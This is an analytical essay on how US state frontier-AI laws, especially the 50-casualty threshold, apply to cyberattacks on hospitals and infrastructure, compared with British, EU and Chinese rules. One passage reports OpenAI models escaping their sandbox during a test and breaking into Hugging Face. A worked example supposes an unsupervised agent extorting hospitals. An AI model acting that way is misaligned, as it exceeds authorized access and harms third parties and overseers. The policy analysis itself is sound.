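Defenders have the same models as attackers. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. Anthropic argues that Mythos can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* accepts this in principle but points out that defenders have to fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one.

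Writing a repair is also only part of the job, because each operator still has to install it. Counting from the day a flaw becomes known, the number of days when attackers can use it is

exposure = (days to write the repair + days to install it) − days to write an attack

Suppose a repair takes 30 days to write and 90 to install, and an attack takes 60 days to write. The site is exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the time to write each to one day, the exposure rises to 90 days, because installation still takes 90. If AI also helped the operator install the repair in 30 days, the exposure would fall to 30. These figures are invented and leave out flaws that attackers find first, but they show that speeding up both sides does not necessarily leave the exposure unchanged.

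Many utilities are slow to install security updates because they are short of staff and money, and because testing or upgrading equipment can interrupt the service. Hospitals have had the same problem. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. According to RUSI, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. AI would help these operators more by making updates cheaper and safer to install than by only finding more flaws. Even a prompt update does not remove an intruder who is already inside, as may have happened in Düsseldorf.

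In the long run, defenders may have an advantage, because developers can use AI to find flaws before they release software. But that would help new systems first. Water pumps and turbines can stay in service for decades, so their controls may remain vulnerable long after ordinary software becomes much harder to attack.

### Official estimates of deaths

Few governments publish estimates of how many people a serious cyberattack would kill. Britain comes close in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version after they have discarded highly unlikely ones. They score its effects from 0 to 5 in each of seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Experts from inside and outside government review the results. The register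 gives these examples of the scale:

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | more than 1,000 | more than 2,000 | tens of billions |

The register's own casualty bands overlap slightly. Its count of casualties includes illness and effects on mental health, so many would not be serious injuries under the American laws. It counts only deaths "directly attributable to the incident", which might leave out many of the deaths that statisticians find after a blackout.

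Cyberattacks on infrastructure have an average impact score of 3, or "moderate", and a likelihood score of 4, which means officials see a 5% to 25% chance of the worst case happening at least once in two years. They base that estimate on the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. Conventional attacks on infrastructure, such as bombings, have a higher impact score of 4 but a lower chance of 1% to 5%.

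The overall score combines all seven areas, so a risk can score 3 because of disruption or cost and cause few deaths. A score of 3 therefore does not mean that officials expect 41 to 200 deaths. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gave it roughly that meaning when it reported up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties for each of the attacks added in the 2026 edition, which were on water companies, data centres and police systems. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials raised the score for a general failure of the water supply to 5 because they expected worse effects on essential services. The guide does not mention a higher estimate of deaths. Even if the score for deaths alone were 3, it would not show whether an attack exceeded the casualty threshold through deaths, because the band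 starts at 41.

The 2025 register's published score of 3 is an average across several kinds of cyberattack, including less damaging ones, so it can also hide much worse cases. One of the cyber scenarios is a winter attack that shuts down Great Britain's whole electricity transmission system. The register gives an accidental failure of the same system the maximum impact score of 5, and there is no obvious reason why the failure would do less harm if hackers caused it.

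Death rates from past blackouts give a rough idea of how many people such a failure could kill. If about 66 million people in Great Britain lost power for a day, about 590 would die at the Spanish rate, 740 at the New York rate and 2,300 at the Texas rate. The Texas rate is probably too high, but the other two may be too low for a British winter. All three estimates are far above 50 deaths. It is much less certain that hackers could shut down the whole system.

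Officials class AI as a long-term risk that can make other emergencies worse, and the 2026 guide does not treat it as a separate emergency with its own number of deaths. The guide warns that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier to launch. Under the 2025 register's method, this would mainly raise the likelihood score, which takes account of attackers' capability. The impact score would rise only if officials decided that AI made a worse attack plausible.

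## Applying the statutory test to the victims of a cyberattack

The American laws use the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways. Before anyone is hurt, a large developer must assess risks that meet the definition, much as British officials score emergencies that have not happened. After an attack, the definition helps determine whether the developer must report it. That duty may apply only if the attack caused more than 50 casualties, and investigators can seldom identify even a handful after an attack on a hospital. Whether such an attack qualifies therefore depends on how courts and state agencies interpret a few short phrases in the laws.

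### Risks before an attack and harm after one

A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the statutes set no minimum probability. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If courts read the AI laws the same way, a small chance of thousands of deaths could be material even if an equally small chance of 60 deaths was not.

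The assessment concerns the chance of exceeding the threshold, not the average number of casualties. Suppose one kind of attack kills 100 people one time in ten and nobody the rest of the time, while another always kills 40. The second kills four times as many people on average, but only the first can meet the definition through deaths.

After an attack, the relevant kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It is unclear whether an attack that could have killed hundreds, but killed four, qualifies. On a narrow reading, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, so it materializes only when the harm reaches one of those totals. On a broad reading, the risk materializes when the dangerous event happens, so the four deaths would qualify.

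Tort law gives the broad reading some support. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Someone who carelessly stores dynamite in a crowded street is liable for a single death, even though the dynamite endangered the whole street. The California Legislature also directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to alert the state to emerging dangers.

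The narrow reading still seems more likely. The broad one would make almost any harmful, unsupervised cyberattack reportable if it could have been much worse, leaving little reason for separate categories that require only one injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026) assume the narrow reading in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies, although the spokesperson was answering a question about an incident without casualties.

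A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable", so if nobody could have foreseen an attack, there was arguably no such risk to materialize, however many people died. Courts in negligence cases usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held the defendant liable to a boy burned by an exploding paraffin lamp, because burns were foreseeable even if the explosion was not. Since tests have shown that models can break into company networks unaided, a developer would struggle to argue that an unsupervised intrusion was unforeseeable. It might have a better case if the intrusion led to a patient's death by an unusual route.

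### "Materially contribute"

The definition requires that the developer's model "materially contribute" to the casualties. A court could read this to require but-for causation, a more than trivial contribution, or only an increase in the risk of death.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Burrage v. United States* (2014) counts against the first reading. A man died after taking heroin with several other drugs, and the experts could say only that the heroin had contributed. The Court held that a sentencing law that applies when death "results" from the use of a drug requires that use to be a but-for cause of the death. It pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead, and the three state legislatures did use the word "contribute".

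British courts have interpreted almost the same phrase in a medical case. In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), a hospital was slow to scan a man with appendicitis, and he developed sepsis that damaged his heart and lungs. He could not prove that prompt treatment would have prevented the damage. The Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, still held the hospital liable because the delay had materially contributed to the sepsis. Under an earlier British case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), any contribution is material unless it is negligible. By that standard, the late blood test in the London death would probably count if it worsened the patient's illness.

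An American court might be stricter. California juries in negligence cases decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. But judges normally also tell them that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, which is the but-for test. A judge used to giving that instruction could apply it to "materially contribute".

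The third reading, that any increase in risk is enough, is the weakest. SB 53 uses the looser phrase "contributing factor" in its rules on retaliation against employees, so the word "materially" in the definition presumably adds a requirement. The middle reading fits the text best.

### "Serious injury"

The New York and Illinois definitions, like California's, leave "serious injury" undefined. All three laws use "bodily injury" in the incident categories and "serious physical injury" in the 24-hour reporting rule. Courts usually assume that different words have different meanings, so "serious injury", which lacks the word "physical", could include severe psychiatric harm.

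Other state laws do define similar terms, but for other purposes:

- New York's car insurance law counts a fracture, a permanent loss of the use of an organ, or an injury that keeps someone from most of their usual activities for at least 90 of the following 180 days.
- California's workplace safety law counts an injury or illness that requires admission to hospital for more than observation or tests, as well as amputations, the loss of an eye and serious permanent disfigurement.
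- California's criminal law counts any "serious impairment of physical condition", with examples that include concussion and loss of consciousness.

These definitions would give very different totals after a hospital attack. New York's definition might include someone who could barely walk for three months because of a botched operation. The Californian workplace test would hardly apply to people who were already in hospital, unless a court counted a longer stay as a new admission. The criminal definition might include a patient who fainted after receiving the wrong dose of a drug.

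None of the frontier AI laws specifies whether an untreated illness counts as an injury. Tort law generally allows a defendant to be held liable for worsening an existing condition, so a stroke patient left paralysed by a delay in treatment would probably count. It is less clear whether a patient who waited in pain for a postponed hip replacement would.

Deaths and serious injuries almost certainly count toward the same total. The statute sets one number for both, "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* (2025), a commentator's summary, shortens this to "death/serious injury to >50 people". If the totals were separate, an attack that killed 50 people and seriously injured another 50 would not qualify, which would be absurd. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, sometimes describes the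 threshold as "fifty deaths", but this seems to be shorthand, since it quotes the full definition elsewhere.

### "Single incident"

The casualties must arise "from a single incident". An attack on a supplier shared by several hospitals could count as one incident, one per hospital, or even one per patient. LawAI warns that a model could endanger hundreds of lives and still fail this part of the test, if the victims would die on different dates and by unconnected routes.

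Insurers and their customers have fought over similar words for decades, because policies often limit the payment for each "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed for two occurrences, one for each plane. Some insurers had agreed to a definition that treated losses from a series of similar causes as one occurrence, and they won. A jury found two occurrences for a group of insurers whose policies left the word undefined.

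California and New York courts have tended to differ on whether several losses count as one event. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a California appeal court held that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel could be one occurrence if they belonged to one organized scheme. In *Arthur A. Johnson v. Indemnity Insurance* (1959), New York's highest court held that two walls that collapsed within an hour of each other in the same rainstorm were two accidents. Courts in the two states could therefore interpret identical AI laws differently.

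The wording in both states favours treating an attack on a supplier as a single incident. The definition refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, so the incident is what the model did, not what later happened on each ward. If the model disabled one supplier in one intrusion, deaths weeks apart in 100 hospitals could all arise from that incident. The argument for a single incident would be much weaker if the model broke into the 100 hospitals one after another, particularly in California, where the legislature deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill.

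### A worked example

Suppose someone sets up an AI agent based on a frontier model, tells it to make money and stops watching it. The agent breaks into a company that supplies patient records to 100 hospitals, disables the records system and demands a ransom. Investigators examine the deaths they hear about and conclude that four patients would probably have survived without the outage. Two years later, a study estimates 60 excess deaths. Property losses stay below $1 billion.

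The agent has carried out both a cyberattack and extortion. LawAI reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, but here nobody chose the target or supervised the attack, so whether the definition is met depends on the casualty count. The estimate of 60 deaths is realistic. Applying the Minnesota team's mortality figures to 100 average American hospitals gives 58 to 64 deaths, counting only Medicare patients who were already there when the attack began.

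The number of casualties still depends on what counts:

| What counts | Casualties | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that investigators confirmed | 4 | no |
| Confirmed deaths, plus one severely injured survivor for each | 8 | no |
| Confirmed deaths, plus 14 moderately injured survivors for each | 60 | yes |
| Excess deaths, with each hospital a separate incident | about 0.6 per incident | no |
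| Excess deaths, leaving out people who would have died within about a month | 13 or 14 | no |
| Excess deaths, with the attack as one incident | 60 | probably |
| Every death for which the outage raised the risk | up to 240 | yes |

The injury figures use the proportions that the NHS found after the Synnovis attack. The estimate of 13 or 14 is based on the Minnesota working paper, in which the rise in deaths within 30 days was less than a quarter of the rise in hospital deaths. That row reflects a poor reading of the law, because courts generally treat hastening a death as causing it. In the 1957 murder trial of the English doctor John Bodkin Adams, the judge told the jury that cutting a life short by weeks was as much murder as cutting it short by years. The count should exclude only deaths that the outage moved from a hospice to a hospital without hastening them.

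The figure of 240 is based on the assumption that the outage raised mortality by a third, which means that about 180 of the patients would have died anyway. The outage may have raised the risk for all 240, but a court that followed *Williams* would want evidence that it affected each patient's illness.

A state, however, would not be suing on behalf of individual patients. It would need to show only that the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, and nothing in the definition requires it to name them. A good estimate of excess deaths is evidence of exactly that, though the margin of error matters. If the study were as precise as the Minnesota team's, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 20 to 100 deaths and its standard error would be about 21. Treating the uncertainty as a bell curve centred on 60, the true number is this many standard errors above the cut-off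 between 50 and 51:

(60 − 50.5) / 21 ≈ 0.45

That corresponds to about a two-in-three chance that the attack killed more than 50 people. This is enough for a civil case, where the state normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, but it would be well below the standard of proof in a criminal case. With the same relative margin of error, the estimate would have to be about 90 deaths for the chance to reach nine in ten.

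The reading in the sixth row therefore seems best, and it puts the attack narrowly over the threshold. But the developer's lawyer could defend the reading in the first row by arguing that a penalty should not depend on victims whom nobody can identify.

No agency has publicly chosen among these readings. California's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a form but doesn't explain how to count casualties. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. Federal clarification could also be slow. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

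### Reporting deadlines and the time needed for proof

The reporting deadlines are far shorter than the time it can take to link deaths to a cyberattack. The trust that runs King's College Hospital disclosed 387 days after the Synnovis attack that the attack had contributed to a death. It may have known some time earlier, because it had already finished its review. Estimates of excess deaths can take much longer. The Minnesota study, published in 2026, covers attacks from 2016 to 2021.

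| State | When the time starts | Deadline | First annual public-safety summary due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | the developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 1 January 2027 |
| New York | the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | the developer learns enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | 1 January 2029 |

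None of these deadlines starts at the time of the attack, so a developer that genuinely does not learn of the deaths until a year later can still report on time. By then, however, the report is too late to help anyone respond to the emergency. When the duty to report begins depends on how much the developer must know first.

In New York and Illinois, a developer can have a duty to report before it has proof. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), a developer that is still investigating may already be late if the facts it has would support a reasonable belief. In criminal law, four Supreme Court justices wrote in *Texas v. Brown* (1983) that police can have probable cause for a search without showing that their suspicion is more likely true than false. If a similar standard applied, a developer that knew its model had disabled records at 100 hospitals could hardly ignore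 research implying about 60 deaths. It could argue that this number is a forecast rather than a fact, and that the outage might have been milder than average.

California's word "discovering" is more ambiguous. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing starts when the injured person suspects wrongdoing, or should suspect it, even if they can't yet prove it. That rule encourages victims to investigate their own injuries promptly. But a court might be less willing to assume that a software company should suspect deaths in hospitals it has never dealt with.

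A developer may not know that its model was involved. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had done it during an internal test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized its models were responsible. Those models were running on OpenAI's own computers. Tracing an attack to a customer's agent or a stolen copy of a model could take far longer.

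In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A large developer must currently describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents and follow that description, but it chooses the methods.

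Information about a hospital attack would also be split between the hospital, which would know who had died, and the developer, which might know what its model had done. All three states let members of the public report incidents, so the hospital could report what it knew, but these laws do not require it to.

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only if "a critical safety incident" is the source of the danger, so such an incident must already have occurred. LawAI points out that this usually means some harm has already happened and more is about to follow. If the records went down an hour ago and no patient has yet been hurt, the rule may not apply, even though a warning would be most useful then.

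A cautious developer could report early anyway. The form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. All three states exempt these reports from public-records requests and publish only anonymized summaries, so outsiders may not learn how a developer or agency interpreted the threshold.

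### Incidents that need only one injury

A developer must report two kinds of critical safety incident even if only one person is killed or injured. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury". The second is a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". The injury need not be serious, so minor physical harm to a patient from a delayed test might be enough.

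However, "results in" and "causing" are stricter than "materially contribute". Under the reasoning in *Burrage*, "results in" would normally require a but-for cause, and "causing" probably would too. The published finding in the London death was that a late blood test was one of several contributing factors, which would not meet that standard. The four confirmed deaths in the worked example would meet it, because investigators concluded that those patients would probably have survived without the outage.

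The worked example would therefore be reportable if the agent was running on stolen weights or if someone had lost control of it. If the weights were stolen, the developer could still argue that the theft was not a but-for cause of the deaths, because the thieves would have carried out the same attack with a freely available model.

Loss of control is harder to judge because the statutes do not define it and, as Arnold and Llerena argue, it is hard to define. If the user had told the agent to make money legally and it attacked the supplier anyway, it had clearly escaped the user's control. If the user had told it to make money by any means, it was unsupervised but still following instructions. A court could then hold that nobody lost control of it, and the developer would have to report the attack only if the casualties exceeded 50. Two attacks with the same four confirmed deaths could therefore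 have different legal results because the users' instructions differed by a few words.

California's protections for employees use a slightly wider definition that also covers unauthorized access to weights resulting only in damage to or loss of property. This may give more employees special protection, but it does not widen what the company must report.

The Hugging Face intrusion is the closest real example of an unsupervised attack by frontier models. Because it injured nobody, it could fall only under the fourth statutory category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the intrusion met every condition. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this, and the intrusion fell far short of demonstrating a materially increased risk of mass casualties.

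The law's exclusion for tests applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to provoke deception, so KQED overstated it in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on another company. If the same intrusion had shut down a hospital's computers and injured one patient, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control, even though the intrusion happened during a test.

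## Whether a casualty count is the right trigger for cyber harm

A high casualty threshold is defensible for assessing risks before an attack, because nobody has to count victims, but it is a poor trigger for reporting cyber harm. Investigators can identify few of the victims, and researchers may need years to estimate the rest. Other regulators rely on facts that emerge sooner, such as a suspected death, a serious break-in or the number of people without power.

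### The case for a high threshold

The main argument for a high threshold is that it limits the duties to extreme events. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American legislators as moving towards a narrower definition of catastrophic risk. It also found that the most demanding state bills had failed while more modest ones became law. A supporter of a high threshold could conclude that a bill with a threshold of one death might never have passed.

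OpenAI's June 2026 proposals for a federal law also concentrate on the most extreme risks. Khan called this focus defensible and, in principle, easier to administer, because an agency has fewer kinds of risk to evaluate. But Khan said it was convenient for developers too, since it shifts work to the government and leaves out fraud, discrimination and other everyday harms.

The argument about burden would be stronger if the duties were heavy. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, pointed out in November 2025 that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use. ARI wanted independent verification and minimum standards, and did not object to the casualty threshold. Because the law mostly requires developers to describe risks, a lower threshold would lengthen their documents more than it would delay their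 products.

Another defence is that an attack that kills nobody can still meet the $1 billion threshold. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. The Change Healthcare attack cost the company's owner about $3 billion in 2024. Similar attacks could qualify if a court counted recovery costs and lost business as property losses.

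Financial cost is a poor substitute for a casualty count. The Synnovis attack contributed to a death and disrupted care for months, but it cost the company only about £33 million. The attack on Ireland's health service cost roughly €100 million. The monetary threshold captures attacks that are ruinous for large companies, but an attack on hospitals can be very dangerous and still fall far below it.

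Supporters can also point out that developers and governments can apply the threshold before anyone is hurt, when the difficulty of counting victims matters less. Under the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A high threshold makes sense for this power because a mistaken order could take a model away from everyone who uses it.

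### OpenAI's two thresholds

The exact casualty threshold seems to have little effect on how at least one developer assesses its models for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explained that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covered many lesser harms.

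OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice, instead refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The fatality figure excludes serious injuries, which California's law also counts, but OpenAI presents it as only one part of a broader definition.

The two frameworks give different figures but describe almost the same levels of cyber capability. In both, a model reaches the second-highest level if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the highest level, which the 2025 framework calls "Critical", if it can do the unaided hacking described earlier or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. "Thousands" of victims is at least 40 times the state threshold, but OpenAI's engineers would look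 for much the same abilities under either definition. California's change from 100 to 50 therefore probably made little difference to cyber testing, though the number could still affect how much remaining risk a company accepts.

A rule that required reporting only for incidents that killed thousands of people would cover no known cyberattack. It would also exclude a repeat of New York's 2003 blackout, which caused about 90 excess deaths. OpenAI instead uses the figure to decide which capabilities to track, and then acts on the capability level a model reaches. This could produce a false alarm if a model reached a high level but could not in practice have caused severe harm. A false alarm could delay development, because the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt work on a model at the highest level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

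### Harm spread over many attacks

Counting casualties separately for each incident misses harm that accumulates over many attacks. This objection to the AI laws does not come from a published source, but hospital research supports it. The Minnesota team's totals imply an average of about one death among Medicare patients per attack, across 74 attacks. If one frontier model had carried out all 74 as separate incidents, the total would have passed 50 deaths, but probably no single attack would have.

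AI could make this pattern more common. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a large increase in existing kinds of cyberattack as a possible cause of severe harm, even if no single attack is worse than before. A law that applies to one incident at a time might not cover such an increase.

Defenders of the laws could reply that ransomware is already a crime, that other laws cover hospital security, and that frontier AI laws should concentrate on new dangers. This is a good reason not to penalize a developer for every crime in which someone used its model, but a weaker reason for the state to remain unaware that one model is involved in dozens of attacks on hospitals. A yearly casualty total for each model would reveal that, though the state would have to estimate it because developers do not have hospital records.

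Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has had to decide how to compare many small accidents with one large one. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* was written for inspectors of major chemical sites, where operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Research had questioned whether large accidents deserve extra weight, so HSE told inspectors to base their judgements on the expected number of deaths a year, which it called potential loss of life:

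potential loss of life = f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + f₃n₃ + …

Here f is how often each kind of accident happens in a year, and n is how many people it kills each time. By this measure, 74 attacks a year that kill one person each are as bad as one attack a year that kills 74. Only the attack that kills 74 could meet the AI laws' casualty threshold through deaths. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance, but the arithmetic applies equally to hospitals.

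### Whether so high a toll is too speculative

Some critics think legislators should not write laws about disasters that have never happened. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected in 2024 that SB 1047 concentrated on hypothetical risks and neglected harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and discrimination. She was objecting to the whole bill, not to its treatment of hacking in particular.

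The objection is particularly strong for cyberattacks, because they have been happening for decades and no investigation is known to have confirmed that any one of them killed even ten people. The estimates of more than 50 deaths come from multiplying average death rates by large numbers of hospitals or households.

Supporters concede part of this. QOSHE's *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025), a reposted Vox article, acknowledges that SB 53 concerns AI disasters that have not yet occurred and that the meaning of catastrophic risk is "up for debate", but argues that a legal definition can still help protect people. OpenAI gives a more specific reason in its Preparedness Framework, which says that developers may need strong safeguards against harm that has never happened if the risk is new.

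The past is also less reassuring than it looks. If the chance of a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people is p in any year, the chance of 25 years without one is

(1 − p)²⁵

If p, the yearly chance of such an attack, is 2%, the chance of 25 years without one is about 60%, so such a run would be unsurprising. That chance falls below 5% only if p is above 11%, so the record is compatible with an average of one such attack every nine or ten years. This calculation treats every year as equally dangerous, but if AI is raising the risk, earlier years are a poor guide. It also assumes that no such attack has happened, which is uncertain because an attack as large as the one on Ascension is estimated to cause 60 to 90 deaths.

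The lack of precedent is therefore a weak argument against making developers study and describe a risk, because the burden is fairly small if the danger turns out to be imaginary. It is a better argument against suspending a model. A government should have evidence about the particular model before suspending it, not just a scenario in which many people die.

### A death toll with a probability attached

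HSE also has a criterion that closely resembles the AI laws' casualty threshold but includes a probability. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate.

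HSE's figure has a documented origin, unlike California's. HSE had studied the risk to people living around the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed HSE's reports, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that judgement. There is no sign that California's legislators took their number from Britain.

HSE developed the criterion with FN-curves, graphs that show how often accidents kill N or more people. Its later guidance extended the limit to other death tolls by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

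F(N) = 0.01 / N

F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. It is one in 1,000 for at least 10 deaths, one in 5,000 for at least 50, and one in 100,000 for at least 1,000. An accident that kills 49 people therefore still matters, and its limit is almost the same as for 50.

The AI statutes set a casualty threshold but no probability threshold, so one developer may treat a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths as "material" and another may not. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of cyber harm and considers both when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, but it publishes no numerical limit. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire an independent verifier to assess whether their measures reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits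 to outweigh it. That benchmark has no fixed probability either.

A limit like HSE's could cover attacks such as the one on the Saudi petrochemical plant, which injured nobody. In the earlier invented example of such a plant, disabling the safety system raised the accident rate to once in 10,000 years. HSE's limit would still allow that rate for an accident that killed 50 people. But if the attacker also created the dangerous condition, each attack had a one in 100 chance of causing an accident. If such attacks were expected once a year, the risk would be 50 times the limit.

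Nearly all the warnings would look like false alarms afterwards. A site with twice the tolerable risk has a one-in-2,500 chance of an accident each year, and a 99% chance of going 25 years without one. Experience would therefore seldom show whether the estimate was right. Estimates of hacking risk are even harder to check, because engineers can study how often valves fail, whereas attackers choose their targets and change their methods. A developer could also stay within a numerical limit by making optimistic assumptions. Publishing the estimate and the reasons for it would at least let outsiders challenge them.

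HSE called its limits guidelines to apply with common sense, and warned that this criterion might not suit very different disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. In later guidance, it told inspectors not to enforce improvements because of this kind of risk alone.

A frontier model is different again, because it could attack many sites. If 1,000 sites each had exactly the tolerable risk, an accident killing 50 or more people would happen at one of them about once every five years. A legislature would have to decide whether to apply its limit to each site or to everything the model might do.

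### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to report much smaller harms. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets four deadlines for a first report to the EU's AI Office:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
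| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of one person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm, even indirectly. These rules do not require the model to have acted without human supervision, so they can also cover cases where a criminal used it as an assistant.

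If frontier models had been involved in the earlier hospital attacks, the London death would probably have been reportable. The Düsseldorf death probably would have been too at first, because prosecutors suspected for about two months that the attack had contributed to it. That report would have been a false alarm, but the developer could have corrected it. Developers must update their reports at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

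These updates suit hospital attacks, where the break-in is known long before the deaths are. But an incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, which could happen within weeks. The London hospital trust disclosed the death more than a year after the attack. By then, a developer might already have sent its final report.

The infrastructure category covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine might not qualify, since the power came back within hours. The blackout would probably qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach, as would the Saudi attack and the Hugging Face intrusion. The breach category therefore matters more for cyberattacks than the infrastructure category does.

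It would also produce the most false alarms. ARI noted that several companies had already found people using their models for cyberattacks, and many such attacks endanger nobody physically. The code does not specify how bad a breach must be to count as serious. Developers can limit the paperwork by combining similar incidents that happen close together into one report.

The European Commission has been more specific than the American states about injuries. Its draft guidance on serious incidents counts a condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). That could include a patient who stayed longer because a test result was late. But Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the guidance covers only "high-risk" AI systems, a separate legal category, and not the reporting duty for general-purpose models, so it is only an indication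 of how the Commission might interpret the code.

CSIS concludes that developers must be ready to report a wider range of incidents in Europe than in the United States, though they usually have longer to do it. For an attack on a hospital, however, the European deadline of five days after learning of the model's involvement would come much sooner than the American one if the developer had to wait for an estimate of 51 casualties.

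### Counting people without power or care

A utility can know within minutes how many customers have lost service. China's rules on reporting cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, rely on facts of this kind. They apply to network operators, not specifically to AI developers, and cover technical faults as well as attacks. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and most others have four, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

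An incident is reportable if it meets any of several conditions, which include financial losses and leaks of personal data. The table shows the conditions most relevant to physical harm. The number of people includes those who lose water, electricity, heating, transport or medical care. The last column, which is not part of the Chinese rules, shows how long a power cut of that size would have to last to kill 51 people at the death rate of the 2003 New York blackout.

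| Grade of incident | People affected | Whole critical system down | Main functions down | Power cut needed for 51 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively large | 100,000 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 days |
| Major | 1 million | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4.5 days |
| Particularly major | 10 million | 6 hours | 24 hours | 11 hours |

The 1 million figure comes from PwC's *The Next Move*. Morgan Lewis gives 10 million for both upper grades, which is probably a mistake.

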